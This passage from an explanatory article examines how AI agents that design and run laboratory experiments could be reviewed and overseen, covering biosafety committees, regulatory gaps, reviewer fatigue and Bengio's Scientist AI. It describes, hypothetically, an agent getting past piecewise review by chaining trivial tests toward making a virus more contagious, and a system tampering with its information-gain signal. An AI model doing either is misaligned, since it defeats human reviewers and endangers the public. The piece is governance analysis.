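These committees include people from outside the institution, which helps prevent a laboratory from approving its own favourite projects. Biosafety committees also offer a model for sorting experiments by risk. Under long-standing guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), some experiments are exempt, some need only a notice to the committee when they start, and others need its approval first. A few also need approval from the NIH.

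Existing review rules have gaps that matter for AI agents that run experiments. Under federal rules, ethics boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge as a research risk, so a board could approve a study whose findings would be dangerous if they spread. The Animal Welfare Act excludes mice bred for research, and the policy that protects them applies to work funded by the Public Health Service. An agent that injects mice at a privately funded company may therefore fall outside both.

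Committee review is also awkward to apply to agents, because researchers normally need permission to change an approved protocol and an agent may change its plan after every result. The protocol would have to describe the full range of choices open to the agent, with limits such as the smallest and largest insulin dose and the blood-sugar level at which it must stop. Some clinical trials already adapt within rules set beforehand.

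Most of these duties depend on the subject of the research and who pays for it, so they don't disappear when an agent designs the study. Rules on AI and on ordering DNA add less than one might expect:

- The European Union's AI Act has requirements for human oversight, but it exempts AI systems built and used solely for scientific research.
- A US framework from 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. A May 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace it.
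- Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024.

None of these measures requires a person to approve an experiment because an AI chose it.

### What scientists and governance proposals ask for

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, is based on interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. It groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Besides checking an agent's final answer, the scientists wanted to know which sources it had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and what information it had accessed.

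The scientists disagreed about which tasks should stay with people. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. A political scientist worried that restrictions on what AI can discuss would obstruct research on political violence. Ai2 concluded that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how they operate.

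The study was exploratory and drew its participants from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so it can identify concerns but not show how common they are. Much of it dealt with reading papers, writing code and analysing data, so it is only indirect evidence about physical experiments.

Several governance proposals from 2026 would give reviewers more power. King wants institutions to prepare a safety case before they deploy an advanced AI scientist. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. He also calls for mandatory human authorisation of high-risk experiments, clear limits on what the system may do, complete audit trails and the ability to suspend the system immediately. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, warns that "governance lags capability" and prioritises reliable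 override, screening and auditing at the point where software controls equipment.

Other proposals concern who is responsible for the results. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that scientists must oversee their agents, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the work, because nobody can hold an agent morally responsible. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay that warns of a "responsibility gap" and suggests that institutions employ specialists to validate AI-assisted work.

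All of these are recommendations. The Toronto campaign was a small test of bounded permissions and audit trails, but no comparable test shows how well a safety case or mandatory authorisation would prevent accidents.

### Does review slow useful work?

Reviewing every test would slow a laboratory badly. GPT-5's work at Ginkgo averaged about 600 reaction mixtures a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 50 hours a day, enough work for six or seven people.

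Approving a whole class of experiments avoids most of the delay of reviewing each one. In Toronto, the agent once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. If it had needed permission for each well, it would have had to wait for the researcher to reply.

The weakness is that a reviewer has to set the limits of the class before knowing everything inside it. A reviewer might approve all temperatures up to 500 °C because runs up to 440 °C went well. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes giving a system in a self-driving laboratory more autonomy only after a long record without incidents, typically hundreds of successful operations. Such a record is good evidence against frequent accidents but not against rare ones. If one run in 1,000 caused a disaster, a laboratory would still have a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without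 a disaster.

### Can reviewers keep up?

Agents can already propose experiments faster than laboratories can run them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of generating ideas to approach zero while physical tests remain expensive.

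This shortage of laboratory time limits how much reviewers have to read, because they only need to see the proposals that are about to use the equipment. Adding more agents does not increase the number of experiments the equipment can run. But automation is increasing the number of tests that laboratories can run, and experiments on computers are limited only by computing power and budget.

Laboratories could also use AI to screen proposals. Liu and colleagues suggest connecting their system to El Agente Seguro, a chemical safety agent that would assess hazards before a person approves the limits. However, the two systems may have learned from the same papers. If none of those papers mentions the vapour, the safety agent is likely to miss it too.

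Adding a human reviewer does not always improve the decision. King cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. These losses were most common in decision-making tasks. A laboratory with a very accurate AI screener might therefore make more mistakes after adding a human reviewer. The laboratory would still need someone to judge questions such as consent and to take responsibility for the decision.

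### Approval by habit

If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer sees 50 a day, a dangerous one arrives about once every 20 working days. By then the reviewer has spent nearly a month approving safe proposals, and approval can become a habit.

Laboratories could slip fake dangerous proposals into the queue to keep reviewers alert and measure how many they catch. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto luggage scans. But reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, and the fakes can only represent dangers somebody has already thought of.

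Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. King points out that scientists who no longer run experiments get less practice, although their skills may be needed most when something unusual happens. One biologist in Ai2's interviews limited their use of AI while learning skills they planned to teach future students.

Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, argues that putting "humans in the loop" gives people a secondary role, and that AI should instead check and strengthen science done by people. This would leave fewer AI-designed experiments to review but give up most of the speed of an autonomous laboratory. Hosseini doubts that the speed is worth much, partly because people still have to sort through large amounts of low-quality output.

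### Harmless tests that add up

Twenty yes-or-no tests can pick out one possibility from about a million, even if each test looks trivial. An agent could work out how to make a virus more contagious this way, and a reviewer who saw each test separately might approve all of them.

Reviewers can respond by approving research programmes as a whole and keeping a running total of the information gained. Gains from successive experiments add up, so a laboratory could name a dangerous question and limit how many bits the agent may learn about it across all its tests. But somebody has to recognise the dangerous question first, and one laboratory's total leaves out tests that the agent or its user runs elsewhere. King's recommendation that suppliers of materials and DNA also screen orders would help, although each supplier sees only its own customers' orders.

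### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has proposed separating the system that suggests experiments from whoever carries them out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without having goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories and weight them by simplicity and how well they explain the data. A second component would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions. If two theories had equal weight and only one predicted that a dose would kill a patient, the system would report a 50% risk instead of picking a theory.

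The system could also suggest experiments. One neural network would learn to estimate expected information gain from outcomes that Scientist AI had simulated, and another would learn to suggest experiments more often when their estimates were higher. People would then run or simulate the suggested experiments and return the data.

If such a network suggested the six tests for the faulty machine in proportion to their EIG, it would never suggest reading the random display but would suggest dismantling the machine 37% of the time. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a guardrail, in which Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an experiment will cause harm and block the experiment if that probability exceeded a threshold.

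"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that an AI would need intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own to pose the dangers the paper describes. Scientist AI, the system it proposes, would have no persistent goals and could act only by answering questions. It would also keep no memory between questions, and its training would not reward it for changing anything in the real world.

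In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) suggested that the most important short-term use of Scientist AI for safety may be to check the actions of other agents. The plan starts with existing language models and leaves the full system for later. In June 2025, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop the approach.

### Is choosing experiments already a goal?

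The paper defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers some outcomes to others. A network that prefers experiments that leave less uncertainty seems to fit that definition. Bengio and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that a system designing experiments might try to tamper with whatever its information gain depends on. They propose excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and having the system predict a hypothetical world that its own computations cannot affect.

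That would deal with tampering, but the network would still prefer an informative experiment to a safe one. The paper's stronger argument is that the system does not pursue this preference over time. A network that suggests one experiment and keeps no memory of it has no reason to acquire a second instrument for later. It could have a reason if people asked for a plan covering a hundred experiments, and the paper acknowledges that asking for plans of action could bring back instrumental goals.

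The guardrail would estimate harm from the same theories that the system uses to choose experiments, so if none of them includes the vapour, the 500 °C run will look both informative and safe. A human reviewer with knowledge from outside those theories would still be useful.

It is also unclear whether anyone can build the full system. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have so far tried the necessary methods only on short theories in narrow fields. They also accept that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. A laboratory could do the same by sending the system's suggestions directly to a robot, or by employing a reviewer who approves everything.
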